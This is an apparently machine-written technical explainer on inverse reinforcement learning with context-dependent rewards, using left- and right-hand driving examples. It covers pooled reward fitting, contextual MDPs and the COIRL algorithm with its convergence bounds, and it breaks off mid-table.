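# Context-conditioned inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards that change with a discrete context

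## Inverse reinforcement learning and rewards that depend on context

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and should explain the recorded behaviour. Labour economists use the idea to estimate what workers want from a job, and robotics engineers use it to derive a machine's objective from expert driving. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that econometrics and machine learning have worked for decades on the same probabilistic model under different names.

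The textbook problem assumes that a single reward function explains all the demonstrations, but often the reward changes with the situation. For example, a driver who keeps to the left in Dover keeps to the right after taking the ferry to Calais. The driver's skill, car and destination may all be the same, but the country determines which lane is rewarded. A variable that selects which reward applies is called a *context*. In this example, the context is the country, which has two possible values.

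### A driver at a junction

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that lead to good results over time, describes the situation of the driver waiting to turn onto a road with two lanes as a Markov decision process (MDP). The *state* s is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including the car's position and speed and what the other cars are doing. The *actions* a are the driver's options, here pulling into the left lane or the right. The *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that state s′ follows when the driver takes action a in state s, and the *reward* r(s, a) scores that action in that state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the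 probability that the driver takes each action in each state.

IRL infers a reward from demonstrations of a policy, usually with known transition probabilities. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes the reward as given and finds the policy with the highest expected discounted total. IRL is useful partly because people find rewards hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said that they could drive competently but could not specify a reward for driving well. A reward also applies to traffic that nobody has recorded, whereas copying the driver's path, though simpler, would soon cause a collision because traffic differs on every trip.

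### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

The inverse problem has too many answers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and they called the size of that set "degeneracy". For a reward R that depends only on the state, the condition is a list of linear inequalities, which Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, gives as

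(Pₐ − P_π)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≤ 0 for every action a.

Here Pₐ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a, P_π is the same table under the observed policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires that no single action leads, on average, to better states than the action the agent took. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequality whatever the agent did, and doubling any reward that satisfies it gives another that also does.

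Because many rewards fit the observed policy, Ng and Russell chose one that separates it as widely as possible from the alternatives, which turns the task into a linear programme. This choice is a convention, since the observed behaviour gives no reason to prefer a wide margin to a narrow one.

Assuming strict optimality causes a second problem, which is the worse of the two in the driver example. Suppose the driver takes the left lane 99 times and the right lane once. An optimal driver would sometimes choose each lane only if both were equally good, so we would have to conclude from the one lapse that the driver has no preference between them, despite the other 99 choices.

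### The maximum-entropy model

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposes that an agent follows a path with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Paths with higher reward are more likely, but none is impossible, so the model can account for a lapse. The method gets its name because this distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the average features of the demonstrations, meaning that it adds no assumptions beyond what the data require.

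The 2008 formula suits a world where actions have certain outcomes. Where chance plays a part, it gives too much weight to paths that end well by luck, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it can then imply risk-seeking behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, conditions each choice only on what the agent could know when making it. Three equations define it:

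Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a now and continuing to act in the same imperfect way. V(s) is the value of being in state s. It is a "soft" maximum of the Q values, which exceeds the ordinary maximum used in the standard theory by at most the logarithm of the number of actions (0.69 when there are two). The last line turns values into probabilities. A computer can solve the system by starting from any guess at Q and repeatedly applying the first two lines. When γ is below 1, each repetition multiplies the error by at most γ.

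Taking logarithms of the last line for two actions a and b and subtracting gives the relation that does most of the work in IRL:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

The log odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their values, so we can infer this difference from how often each action is chosen. A zero reward no longer fits all behavior, since in a one-off choice between two lanes it predicts that each lane is chosen half the time. However, Kang shows that the choices determine the reward only up to *reward shaping*, a change built from an arbitrary function of the state that leaves the policy unchanged.

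The randomness in the agent's actions can be explained in two ways. In the machine-learning model, the agent gains something from varying its actions. In the economists' dynamic discrete choice model, the agent always takes the best action, but each option carries a random bonus that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two models produce identical behaviour when their scales match. The driver's one lapse in a hundred might be carelessness, or a van might have been in the way, and an observer cannot tell which from recorded states and actions.

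The model describes real drivers reasonably well. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On 7,403 withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. Always predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%, and the best rival IRL method scored 77.7%, so the model's advantage over other IRL methods was small. The researchers used one set of reward weights for all 25 drivers at all hours of the day.

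### Feature expectations and the fitting gradient

A reward with a free number for every state and action needs a great deal of data, so many methods describe each situation by a short list of *features* φ(s, a), such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car, and make the reward a weighted sum θ·φ(s, a). The total reward of a policy then depends on the policy only through its *feature expectations*,

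μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)],

the discounted sums of the features that the policy produces on average. The policy's value is θ·μ(π). Abbeel and Ng drew the useful consequence: a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's earns what the demonstrator earns under the true weights, even if nobody ever learns what those weights are.

Fitting the maximum-entropy model amounts to the same matching. Take as the loss the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer derive its gradient with respect to the weights as

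expected feature sums under the current model − observed feature sums in the demonstrations.

If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the feature sums are discounted counts of state visits, and the gradient is expected visits minus observed visits. (Ziebart and colleagues use the opposite sign because they maximise the likelihood.) Each round of fitting solves the soft value equations for the current weights, runs the resulting policy forward to count its expected visits to each state, and lowers the reward in states the policy visits more often than the demonstrator did. Fitting stops when the expected and observed visits match. If the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, the derivative of the reward replaces the features and the loop stays the same.

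For the driver's lane choice, let the only feature be 1 for the left lane and 0 for the right, with weight θ, and suppose the demonstrations use the left lane 99% of the time. At θ = 0, the model assigns the left lane a probability of 0.50, so the gradient of the loss is 0.50 − 0.99 = −0.49, and a gradient descent step raises θ. At θ = 2, the probability is 0.88 and the gradient is −0.11. The gradient reaches zero at θ = log 99.

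### Adding the context

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave the standard definition of a *contextual MDP*, which describes a family of problems that differ by context. It has a set of contexts C, one set of states, one set of actions, and a function that assigns to each context c its own MDP over those states and actions. Transition probabilities, rewards and starting conditions may all vary with c. A *context-dependent reward* is a function r(s, a, c), and the soft value equations hold within each context separately, with c as an added argument of Q, V and π. Feature expectations also depend on the context. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) write the value of a policy as the context's reward weights times the policy's feature expectations in that context. They studied the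 treatment of sepsis, with patient characteristics such as age and weight as the context.

One can formally make the context part of the state and leave the theory unchanged. Some contexts never change, though, as a patient's age effectively doesn't during a course of treatment. Hallak and colleagues objected that such a context splits the enlarged state space into separate pieces with no transitions between them, and that lumping the pieces together makes it harder to generalise.

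An early driving experiment shows how fitted reward weights change with context. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator, for two minutes each, on the same three-lane highway, and fitted each style separately. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for a "nice" driver, who avoided other cars, and +0.234 for a "nasty" driver, who aimed at them. The method's guarantee covers only the match in feature expectations, so the sizes of these weights are not very reliable, but the change of sign is consistent with how the two drivers behaved.

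The lane example has the same reversal in its simplest form. The driver is at the junction and makes one choice, left lane or right, after which the problem ends. The context c is the traffic rule, L (drive on the left) or R (drive on the right). Under either rule the driver obeys with probability 0.99. With no future to consider, Q is just the reward, and the relation between log odds and values gives

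r(left, L) − r(right, L) = log(0.99 / 0.01) = log 99 ≈ 4.6

r(left, R) − r(right, R) = −log 99 ≈ −4.6.

The gap between the two lanes' rewards is larger the more reliably the driver obeys the rule. It would be 2.2 at 90% obedience and 6.9 at 99.9%. The rule determines which lane has the higher reward. Only the gap matters, because adding 10 to both rewards would not change the driver's choices.

Whether the reward depends on the context is partly determined by how the features are defined. The weight on a "left lane" feature must change sign when the rule changes, but a "lawful lane" feature can have the same weight of 4.6 in both countries because it already accounts for the rule. Someone who knows what matters about the context can write the second feature by hand. Context-conditioned IRL is for cases where that knowledge is missing or incomplete.

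### Known or hidden, fixed or changing

The quantities a learner must infer depend on whether the demonstrations include their contexts and whether the context can change during a demonstration.

| | Fixed during a demonstration | Changing during a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Each recorded trip carries the name of its country | A trip crosses a border, and the recording marks where |
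| **Hidden** | Trips from both countries, with no labels | A trip crosses a border at an unmarked moment |

Hallak and colleagues note that when there are only a few contexts, all known and fixed, one can learn a separate model for each. Belogolovsky and colleagues also assume known, fixed contexts, but they learn a single mapping from context to reward, which gives rewards even for contexts absent from the demonstrations. When the context labels are missing, the learner must group the demonstrations by context and fit the rewards at the same time. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) treats a problem of this kind, in which demonstrators have varying intentions and the intention behind each demonstration is unrecorded. If the context changes during a demonstration, the method must also specify how it changes. A driver who sees the border coming may start moving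 across before reaching it, so that behaviour under one rule reflects the reward under the next.

"Hidden" here means hidden from whoever is fitting the reward. The driver at the junction, for example, knows which side of the road the law requires. Hallak and colleagues use the word for context hidden from the agent that has to act, such as a website that has no access to the age or sex of the visitor it is serving.

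A context can also alter behaviour by changing the dynamics (the transition probabilities) while the reward stays the same. Hallak and colleagues analysed only this case. A change in dynamics is easy to mistake for a change in reward. This could happen in the lane example if the trip continued after the choice of lane and no law favoured either lane, but roadworks in one town sent cars in the left lane into a long queue. If the state after choosing left is worth 5 less than the state after choosing right, and γ = 0.9, the gap in Q is 4.5 in favour of the right lane, and the driver picks it 98.9% of the time. An observer who did not know about the roadworks would see something very close to a drive-on-the-right rule. Belogolovsky and colleagues avoid this mistake by assuming that the transition probabilities of every context are known or can be estimated separately beforehand, so that the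 fit can subtract the value of what comes next and attribute only the remainder to the reward.

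## What happens when one reward is fitted to demonstrations from several contexts

Suppose someone records the driver's lane choices in Dover and in Calais, then loses the country labels. The maximum-entropy fit still returns a reward. This is a *pooled reward*, meaning one reward fitted to demonstrations from several contexts without using the context.

### Pooling the two lane rules

Let w be the share of demonstrations that come from right-hand roads. The driver obeys either rule with probability 0.99, so the share of right-lane choices in the pooled data is

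p = 0.99w + 0.01(1 − w).

Fitting stops when the model's probability of choosing the right lane equals p, the fraction of demonstrations that use that lane. The fitted reward gap r(right) − r(left) is then log(p / (1 − p)).

With equal data from both countries, p is 0.5 and the gap is 0. The fitted driver chooses a lane at random and breaks the rule half the time, whereas the real driver broke it once in a hundred choices. If 80% of the data come from right-hand roads, p is 0.794 and the gap is about 1.35. The fitted driver is then wrong about 21% of the time on right-hand roads and 79% of the time on left-hand roads. A controller that maximised this reward would always take the right lane, even in Dover, where that is illegal.

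More data does not help, because the fitted gap converges to 1.35, while the true gaps are 4.6 on right-hand roads and −4.6 on left-hand roads. The standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n recorded choices, so it falls from 0.25 after 100 choices to 0.025 after 10,000.

The average of the two true gaps, weighted 80 to 20, would be 2.76 rather than 1.35. The fit gives a different number because it averages the behaviour first and then finds a reward to explain the result. The same happens on longer trips, where fitting stops once the policy reproduces the feature averages of the whole data set. A policy can do that without resembling any demonstrator. For example, when trips have ten identical junctions and each rule supplies half the data, the real driver keeps to one lane throughout on 90% of trips. The policy fitted to the pooled data uses each lane five times per trip on average,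 matching the data, but keeps to one lane on only about one trip in 500.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, compared pooled and context-aware learning on four simulated tasks where the context is the goal. A point has to reach a position in a maze, a four-legged "ant" has to walk forwards or backwards, one robot arm has to sweep an object to a target, and another has to push a mug to a target. The pooled method was adversarial IRL (AIRL), trained on all the demonstrations together. AIRL approximates the maximum-entropy fit by training a classifier to tell the demonstrator's actions from those of a learning policy, and the reward is one component of that classifier. The researchers' own method infers the context from a single demonstration of each new task. The table gives average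 returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Random policy | Pooled AIRL | Context-aware method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | −51.39 | −18.15 | −7.37 | −5.21 |
| Ant | −55.65 | 127.61 | 846.18 | 968.80 |
| Sweeper | −259.71 | −152.78 | −74.17 | −50.86 |
| Mug pusher | −106.88 | −51.56 | −27.16 | −23.36 |

The context-aware method closes between 88% and 95% of the gap between random and expert performance on every task. Pooled AIRL closes 72% in the maze but only 18% for the ant. The ant's two goals are opposites, like the two lane rules, so they would cancel in a pooled fit. In the maze, a policy that heads for the middle of the possible goals probably ends up fairly close to each one.

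A second test reused the learned rewards after a change in the environment. The researchers moved the maze barrier to the other side and trained a new policy on each reward. The pooled reward produced a return of −29.07 and the context-aware reward −9.04, compared with −5.37 for an expert. With the ant's two front legs disabled, the pooled reward produced −76.21 and the context-aware reward 152.62. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure in the maze to AIRL learning an "average" reward and policy across the tasks.

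The ant's score in the first test fits that diagnosis well, but the moved-barrier test is weaker evidence for it. Another baseline inferred the context and still scored −29.72 in that test, because its classifier's output had become uninformative as a reward. The comparison is also uneven because pooled AIRL has no input indicating which goal is wanted. Its scores therefore reflect how much knowing the context helps, and better training could not have eliminated the difference for any pooled method.

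Recent evidence from mixed driving styles is limited. In a master's thesis, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) fitted one reward to equal parts of selfish, cooperative and self-sacrificing driving at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The resulting driver got across in 23.6% of runs, collided in 18.0% and ran out of time in 58.4%. The three experts got across in 70%, 54% and 0% of runs, so the driver fell well below their 41% average, although Koev describes rewards of this kind as an arbitrary average. In a smaller grid version, the driver fitted to all three styles stopped before the junction and never crossed. An approximate method can apparently settle near one style, here the most cautious, instead of midway between them. All the experts were computer-generated, and one never completed the task, so the result may not carry over to real traffic.

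### Averaging comparisons instead of demonstrations

The same problem arises when people compare options instead of demonstrating a task. Chatbot developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which then guides the chatbot's training. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a reward model learns when the data omit something that affected people's answers, such as who was answering. They call the missing variable *hidden context*. The standard fit applies the lane-choice model to pairs of options, with utilities in place of rewards. The researchers proved that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted utilities rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

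A Borda count measures how often an option wins comparisons, but not how strongly people prefer it. In one example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted model ranks that information low, although it would help the low-income minority far more than it would bother the majority. The model's ranking matches the ranking by average utility when the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. In general, though, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are.

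With two options, comparisons and demonstrations average in the same way, so 80% right-hand data would give a share of 0.794 in both cases. The results can differ with a third option. Suppose the driver can also wait at the junction until a local car shows which side to use. The lawful lane is worth 6, waiting 4 and the unlawful lane 0, and the two rules are equally common. Averaged over the rules, waiting is worth 4 and each lane 3, so waiting is the best choice for someone who does not know the rule. The demonstrators know the rule, so they take the lawful lane 88% of the time and wait 12% of the time. The pooled demonstrations therefore contain 44% left, 44% right and 12% waiting, and waiting has the lowest pooled reward. In comparisons, waiting is preferred to a given lane 12% of the time where that lane is lawful and 98% of the time where it is not. The average is 55%, so waiting has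 the highest pooled utility. Comparisons can thus reveal a good compromise that is almost absent from demonstrations, because people who know the context rarely need it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect in a real data set, where half the comparisons favour the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpful half gave the harmful answer a higher reward in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmless half and 25.1% for a model trained on both halves without labels marking which half each comparison came from. To address this, they predict a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the response accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in utility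 on the separate halves, but only 53% on the combined data. Such a drop can be a sign that a context is missing, even if nobody knows what it is.

### The case for a single reward

A single reward fitted to all the demonstrations can represent both lane rules exactly if the state includes the context. The mistake in each of these examples is therefore leaving the context out, not pooling the demonstrations. But including the context makes the state larger, so learning takes more data and computation.

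A driving simulation experiment shows that one reward can serve both left-hand and right-hand traffic, with lane direction serving as the "lawful lane" feature. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained driving policies by reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, one term of which penalises driving against the lane direction. Only the map encodes which side of the road a country uses. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a policy trained solely on right-hand US cities scored 0.747 for realism, and a policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The experiment involved no IRL, and each simulated car started from a recorded position, so it was usually on the correct side already.

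The state can also reveal the context by accident, which makes a pooled reward look better than it is. Suppose a trip has many junctions and the state includes the car's current lane. In equal amounts of data from both rules, drivers choose their current lane again 98% of the time, whichever lane that is. The pooled reward is therefore about 3.9 higher for staying in the current lane than for switching. This works for most of a trip in either country, but when leaving a car park, the fitted driver has no current lane and picks one at random. After entering the wrong lane, a real driver returns to the lawful one at the next junction 99% of the time, while the fitted driver stays in the wrong lane 98% of the time.

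A policy may ignore the map even when it receives the map as input. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate drivers in Singapore and tested it in Boston, where it failed in 63.3% of scenarios. Its inputs included the nearby lanes, yet in one episode a car kept left into oncoming traffic and hit another head-on. The difference in driving side explains only part of such failures, since mirroring the Singapore map barely helped a policy trained in Boston. Still, the Singapore drivers had all kept left, so the policy didn't have to use the map to choose a side when imitating them.

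### When to split the data

If the context is recorded, the obvious remedy is to fit a separate reward for each context. If it isn't, someone has to decide whether differences in behaviour reflect different rewards.

If each trip includes only one lane choice, data that are 79.4% right-lane could come from a mixture of the two rules or from a single careless driver under the right-hand rule, whose left-lane choices are noise. The two explanations predict different behavior on longer trips. Over ten junctions, the careless driver would keep right every time on about 10% of trips, whereas a mixture of the two rules would do so on about 72%.

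Demonstrations may also differ because the demonstrators differ in skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method for learning from several demonstrators when none is optimal. In the lane example, a learner driver who obeys the right-hand rule 80% of the time has a gap of 1.4, against 4.6 for the experienced driver. Pooling equal numbers of their choices gives a gap of 2.1, which misjudges how reliable each driver is but still ranks the lawful lane first. Pooling therefore does much less harm here than across opposite rules. However, behaviour does not always show whether a driver lacks skill or is following a different rule. A British visitor who drifts left in Calais out of habit wants to obey French law but looks like someone following another rule.

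Methods that sort drivers by how they drive can mistake a driver's situation for their style. *HAD-Gen* (2025) groups vehicles into driving styles by features of their paths, then infers one maximum-entropy reward for each group. A driver stuck behind a lorry could easily be put in the cautious group. Some parts of the reward may not need to be split by group. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted a separate reward to each driver and found that lowering the risk of a collision in front or behind mattered to most drivers, while the importance of speed, comfort and interaction with other cars varied.

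Splitting also leaves less data for each fit. If 80% of 100 lane choices come from right-hand roads, only 20 come from left-hand roads. There is an 82% chance that those 20 contain no lapse, which would make the best-fitting gap infinite unless the method penalises large rewards. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, ran into a related problem when inferring which cells of a small grid were forbidden to two kinds of traveller. They fitted separate preferences but assumed that both kinds faced the same forbidden cells, so they could use all 20 recorded paths to find them. Their method found the real obstacles but also marked some unvisited cells as forbidden. If they had inferred the forbidden cells separately for each kind of traveller, using ten paths each, each fit would have had at least as many unvisited cells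 to get wrong.

Whether to fit separate rewards therefore depends on how much the rewards differ. If drivers keep to the right 99% of the time in one country and 98.5% in another, the usual large-sample approximation implies that separate fits estimate each country's reward gap between the lanes more accurately than a pooled fit only after roughly 800 to 1,200 recorded choices per country. For Dover and Calais, ten choices from each would usually be enough to show that the preferred lane is reversed.

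## Learning a map from known contexts to rewards

When every demonstration has a context label, there are three main ways to use it. The first is to fit a separate reward to each context. This requires no assumption about how the contexts are related, but demonstrations from one context do not help infer the rewards for others, and a context without demonstrations gets no reward. The second is to add the context to the state and run an ordinary IRL method on the larger problem. The third is to learn a map from a description of the context to reward weights. This map also covers contexts without demonstrations, as long as their descriptions resemble those of demonstrated contexts in some useful way.

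Belogolovsky and colleagues developed the learned map under the name contextual inverse reinforcement learning (COIRL).

### The cost of enlarging the state

A problem with 12 states and 100 contexts has 1,200 states once the context is part of the state. The extra states add computation every time an IRL method solves for the best policy.

Belogolovsky and colleagues measured the effect on computing time in a three-by-four grid, where each context was a different set of preferences over the cells. They ran COIRL on the original 12 states and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm on the enlarged problem, with the same planning code for both. The projection algorithm's time per iteration rose with the number of contexts, while COIRL's stayed flat. COIRL also earned more of the true reward on 100 test contexts, although the projection algorithm eventually matched more of the expert's individual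 actions.

The two designs could represent the same rewards in this test, because the features of the enlarged problem were products of context and state features. Their running times differed because a COIRL update solves the problem for one sampled context, whereas an iteration on the enlarged problem solves it for all of them. No transitions connect one context to another, so a program could work through the enlarged problem one context at a time, which would probably eliminate much of the extra running time. Unlike COIRL, it would still need a finite list of contexts.

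### The COIRL loss

COIRL describes a context by a vector c of d non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and a state by a vector φ(s) of k features. The reward is

r(s, c) = cᵀWφ(s),

where W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns. Each row contains the reward weights of one "pure" context. A context that is 70% the first kind and 30% the second gets the corresponding average of two rows.

With known transition probabilities, the value of a policy π in context c is cᵀWμ_c(π), where μ_c(π) stands for the policy's feature expectations in that context. Let π* be the expert's policy. The loss is

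Loss(W) = E_c[ max_π cᵀWμ_c(π) − cᵀWμ_c(π*) ].

The loss is the value, averaged over contexts, that the expert would give up by not following the best policy if W were the true table. It cannot be negative, because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates in the maximum. It is zero when the expert's policy is optimal under W in every context. COIRL therefore assumes a strictly optimal expert, as Ng and Russell do, and does not allow for lapses as the maximum-entropy model does.

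The loss is convex in W, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum. For a fixed policy π, the expression in the brackets is linear in W. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is an average of convex functions. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, use the same argument for the "suboptimality loss", which has the same form. Their field is inverse optimisation, the study of how to infer someone's objective from the solutions that person chooses.

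The loss has kinks at tables where the best policy changes, and it has no gradient there. A *subgradient* does the same job: it is the slope of a flat surface that touches the loss at W and never rises above it. Let π̂ be the best policy under W in each context, and let Z be any other table. Since π̂ is only one of the candidates in the maximum for Z,

Loss(Z) ≥ E_c[ cᵀZ(μ_c(π̂) − μ_c(π*)) ].

The right-hand side is linear in Z and equals Loss(W) when Z = W, so it is the surface we need. Its slope is

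g(W) = E_c[ c (μ_c(π̂) − μ_c(π*))ᵀ ],

a table of the same shape as W. Like the maximum-entropy gradient, it is expected features minus observed features, but the expected features come from the single best policy, and the context vector determines which rows the difference affects. A neural network can replace the linear map and train on the same difference, but the loss is then generally no longer convex.

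### One update in the lane example

As before, the only feature is 1 for the left lane and 0 for the right. W then has two entries, (w_L, w_R), one for each rule. Suppose fitting starts at (−0.71, −0.71), which has length 1 and favours the right lane in both countries. The next demonstration comes from Dover, where c = (1, 0), and the driver keeps left.

Under the current W, the best policy in Dover is to take the right lane, so its expected feature is 0. The driver's feature is 1. The loss on this demonstration is −0.71 × (0 − 1) = 0.71, and the subgradient is (0 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−1, 0). A step of size 1 against the subgradient gives

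(−0.71, −0.71) − (−1, 0) = (0.29, −0.71).

Dividing this vector by its length, 0.77, gives (0.38, −0.92). The reward now correctly favours the left lane in Dover and the right lane in Calais. Further lawful demonstrations have zero loss, so they don't change W.

The fitted weights have the right signs, but their sizes mean very little. The driver's true reward gap is 4.6 under both rules, yet the fitted weight for Calais is more than twice the size of the weight for Dover. Dividing by the length also moved the Calais weight from −0.71 to −0.92 without any new evidence from Calais. A different starting point would have led to different sizes.

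### Contexts that share nothing

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are *one-hot* encodings, in which each context has its own entry, set to 1 for that context and 0 for all others. Multiplying a one-hot vector by W selects one row of W, so an update for Dover changes only the Dover row, apart from the rescaling. The learned map then becomes equivalent to the first design, which has a separate reward for each context, and COIRL needs no less data than separate fits.

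Contexts share data only when their descriptions overlap. Suppose W has a third row for driving at night, and a night trip on a left-hand road has the context (½, 0, ½). A night demonstration from Dover then changes the weights for night driving in Calais too. This helps if darkness matters in the same way in both places. If it matters only on left-hand roads, a linear map needs another context entry for the combination of night and left-hand driving to express that.

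Neural networks can learn such combinations from data. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) uses maximum-entropy IRL to train a network that predicts a driving planner's reward function from the current situation. The network infers the situation from the features and actions of candidate driving policies, and this context varies continuously. Modular networks can also share some parts of a reward and separate others.

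### Rewards that are zero

As under Ng and Russell's conditions, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so its COIRL loss is always zero. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) describe the usual remedy in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, which is to require the weights to have length 1. COIRL's subgradient method does this by dividing W by its length after each step. Belogolovsky and colleagues remark that the constraint loses no generality, since rescaling a reward does not change the best policy.

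That is true of W as a whole, but not of the individual contexts. In the lane example, W = (1, 0) has length 1 and zero loss for a driver who always obeys the law, but it assigns no preference in Calais.

The problem is worse for a driver who breaks the rule once in a hundred choices. As long as both weights have the right sign, the loss is 0.01|w_L| in Dover and 0.01|w_R| in Calais. With equal data from both, the average loss is 0.0071 for a table with weights of equal size, (0.71, −0.71), but 0.005 for the table (1, 0). Among all tables of length 1, the loss is therefore lowest when one country's weight is zero. Without the constraint on length, the best table would be zero in both countries.

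With one-hot contexts, a simple solution is to scale each row separately to length 1. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose a more general one, the *incenter*, which is the direction furthest from the boundary of the set of weights that fit the data. For an always-lawful driver, the boundary consists of the tables in which one weight is zero. The incenter lies halfway between them at (0.71, −0.71), so the weights give a clear preference in both countries. When no single non-zero objective explains the data, as with choices that include lapses, they relax the incenter into a loss that an algorithm can minimise.

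### How fast the fit converges

Belogolovsky and colleagues analyse two main algorithms. *Projected subgradient descent* takes the step shown above and rescales W to length 1. *Exponential weights* multiplies each entry of W by the exponential of minus the step size times the subgradient, then rescales the entries so that they sum to 1. After T updates, the average of the successive tables has a loss that exceeds the true table's loss by at most a constant times

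√(dk) / ((1 − γ)√T) for projected subgradient descent, and

√(log dk) / ((1 − γ)√T) for exponential weights.

In both cases, halving the error bound takes four times as many updates. The two bounds grow at different rates as the table gets larger. With 8 context variables and 42 state features, dk is 336, so the first numerator is about 18 and the second about 2.4.

This comparison unfairly favors exponential weights because the two methods fix the size of W differently. If all 336 entries are equal and sum to 1, W has a Euclidean length of only 0.055, which also shrinks every loss. Exponential weights has a real advantage only when a few entries make up most of the total. It also cannot represent negative weights, so the lane example would need separate features for the left and right lanes.

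Both algorithms need only one demonstration per context, not the expert's exact feature expectations, because errors that average out to zero do not change the rate. Cutting each demonstration off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps adds at most about ε to the error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the cutoff is 46 steps.

A low COIRL loss does not mean that the learned reward leads to good behaviour, since W = 0 also has a low loss. Sakaue and colleagues separate the loss from the *regret*, which is the true value lost by acting on the learner's successive guesses. COIRL fits their setting if we treat the entries of W as one unknown vector of length n = dk. For an optimal expert, the standard analysis of subgradient steps bounds the sum of regret and loss over T rounds by a multiple of √T. The average true value lost per round therefore also falls towards zero, which is a more useful guarantee than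 one on the loss alone. This guarantee requires a projection that shortens W only when it is too long.

Newer algorithms do much better in theory. Sakaue and colleagues gave an efficient method with total regret of order n log T, and proved that no method can get below order n. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap with an efficient algorithm whose total regret stays within a constant multiple of n, however many rounds there are. The bound also covers an expert who does not optimise, so it would suit the driver who lapses.

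### The ellipsoid method and its demands on the expert

A third COIRL algorithm encloses every table that could still be the true one in an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, and follows a policy that is optimal for the table at the centre. If that policy falls short of the best by more than ε, the expert reveals the feature expectations of an optimal policy. The expert's policy beats the learner's by more than ε under the true table but does no better under the centre table, so the true table must lie on one side of a cut through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

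Each cut shrinks the ellipsoid by a known factor, and a small region around the true table always survives, so the number of cuts is limited. It is at most

2dk(dk + 1) log(4k√(dk) / ((1 − γ)ε)).

For the one-step lane example, with one feature, two contexts, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 76. The bound grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas the number of updates the two descent methods need is proportional to 1/ε². It holds even if an adversary picks the order of the contexts.

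In return, the expert has to do much more, watching the learner in every new context, judging whether its whole policy is within ε of the best, and supplying exact feature expectations whenever it isn't. Belogolovsky and colleagues also give a version in which the expert judges single actions and demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong. This version averages a large batch of demonstrations before each cut, so that chance variation is unlikely to discard the true table. With k = 3, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their formula requires more than 46 million demonstrations per cut. That is a worst-case figure, but this version loses the theoretical advantage because the total now grows with 1/ε², as it does for the descent methods.

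### A driving simulator with different priorities

Belogolovsky and colleagues compared the algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway, where the learner steers one car past slower traffic and may leave the road. The context sets the priorities. An ambulance should go fast, avoid collisions and drive off-road if necessary, while a bus should avoid both collisions and leaving the road. In one test, the true table before rescaling was as follows.

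| Pure context | Speed | No collision | Staying on the road |
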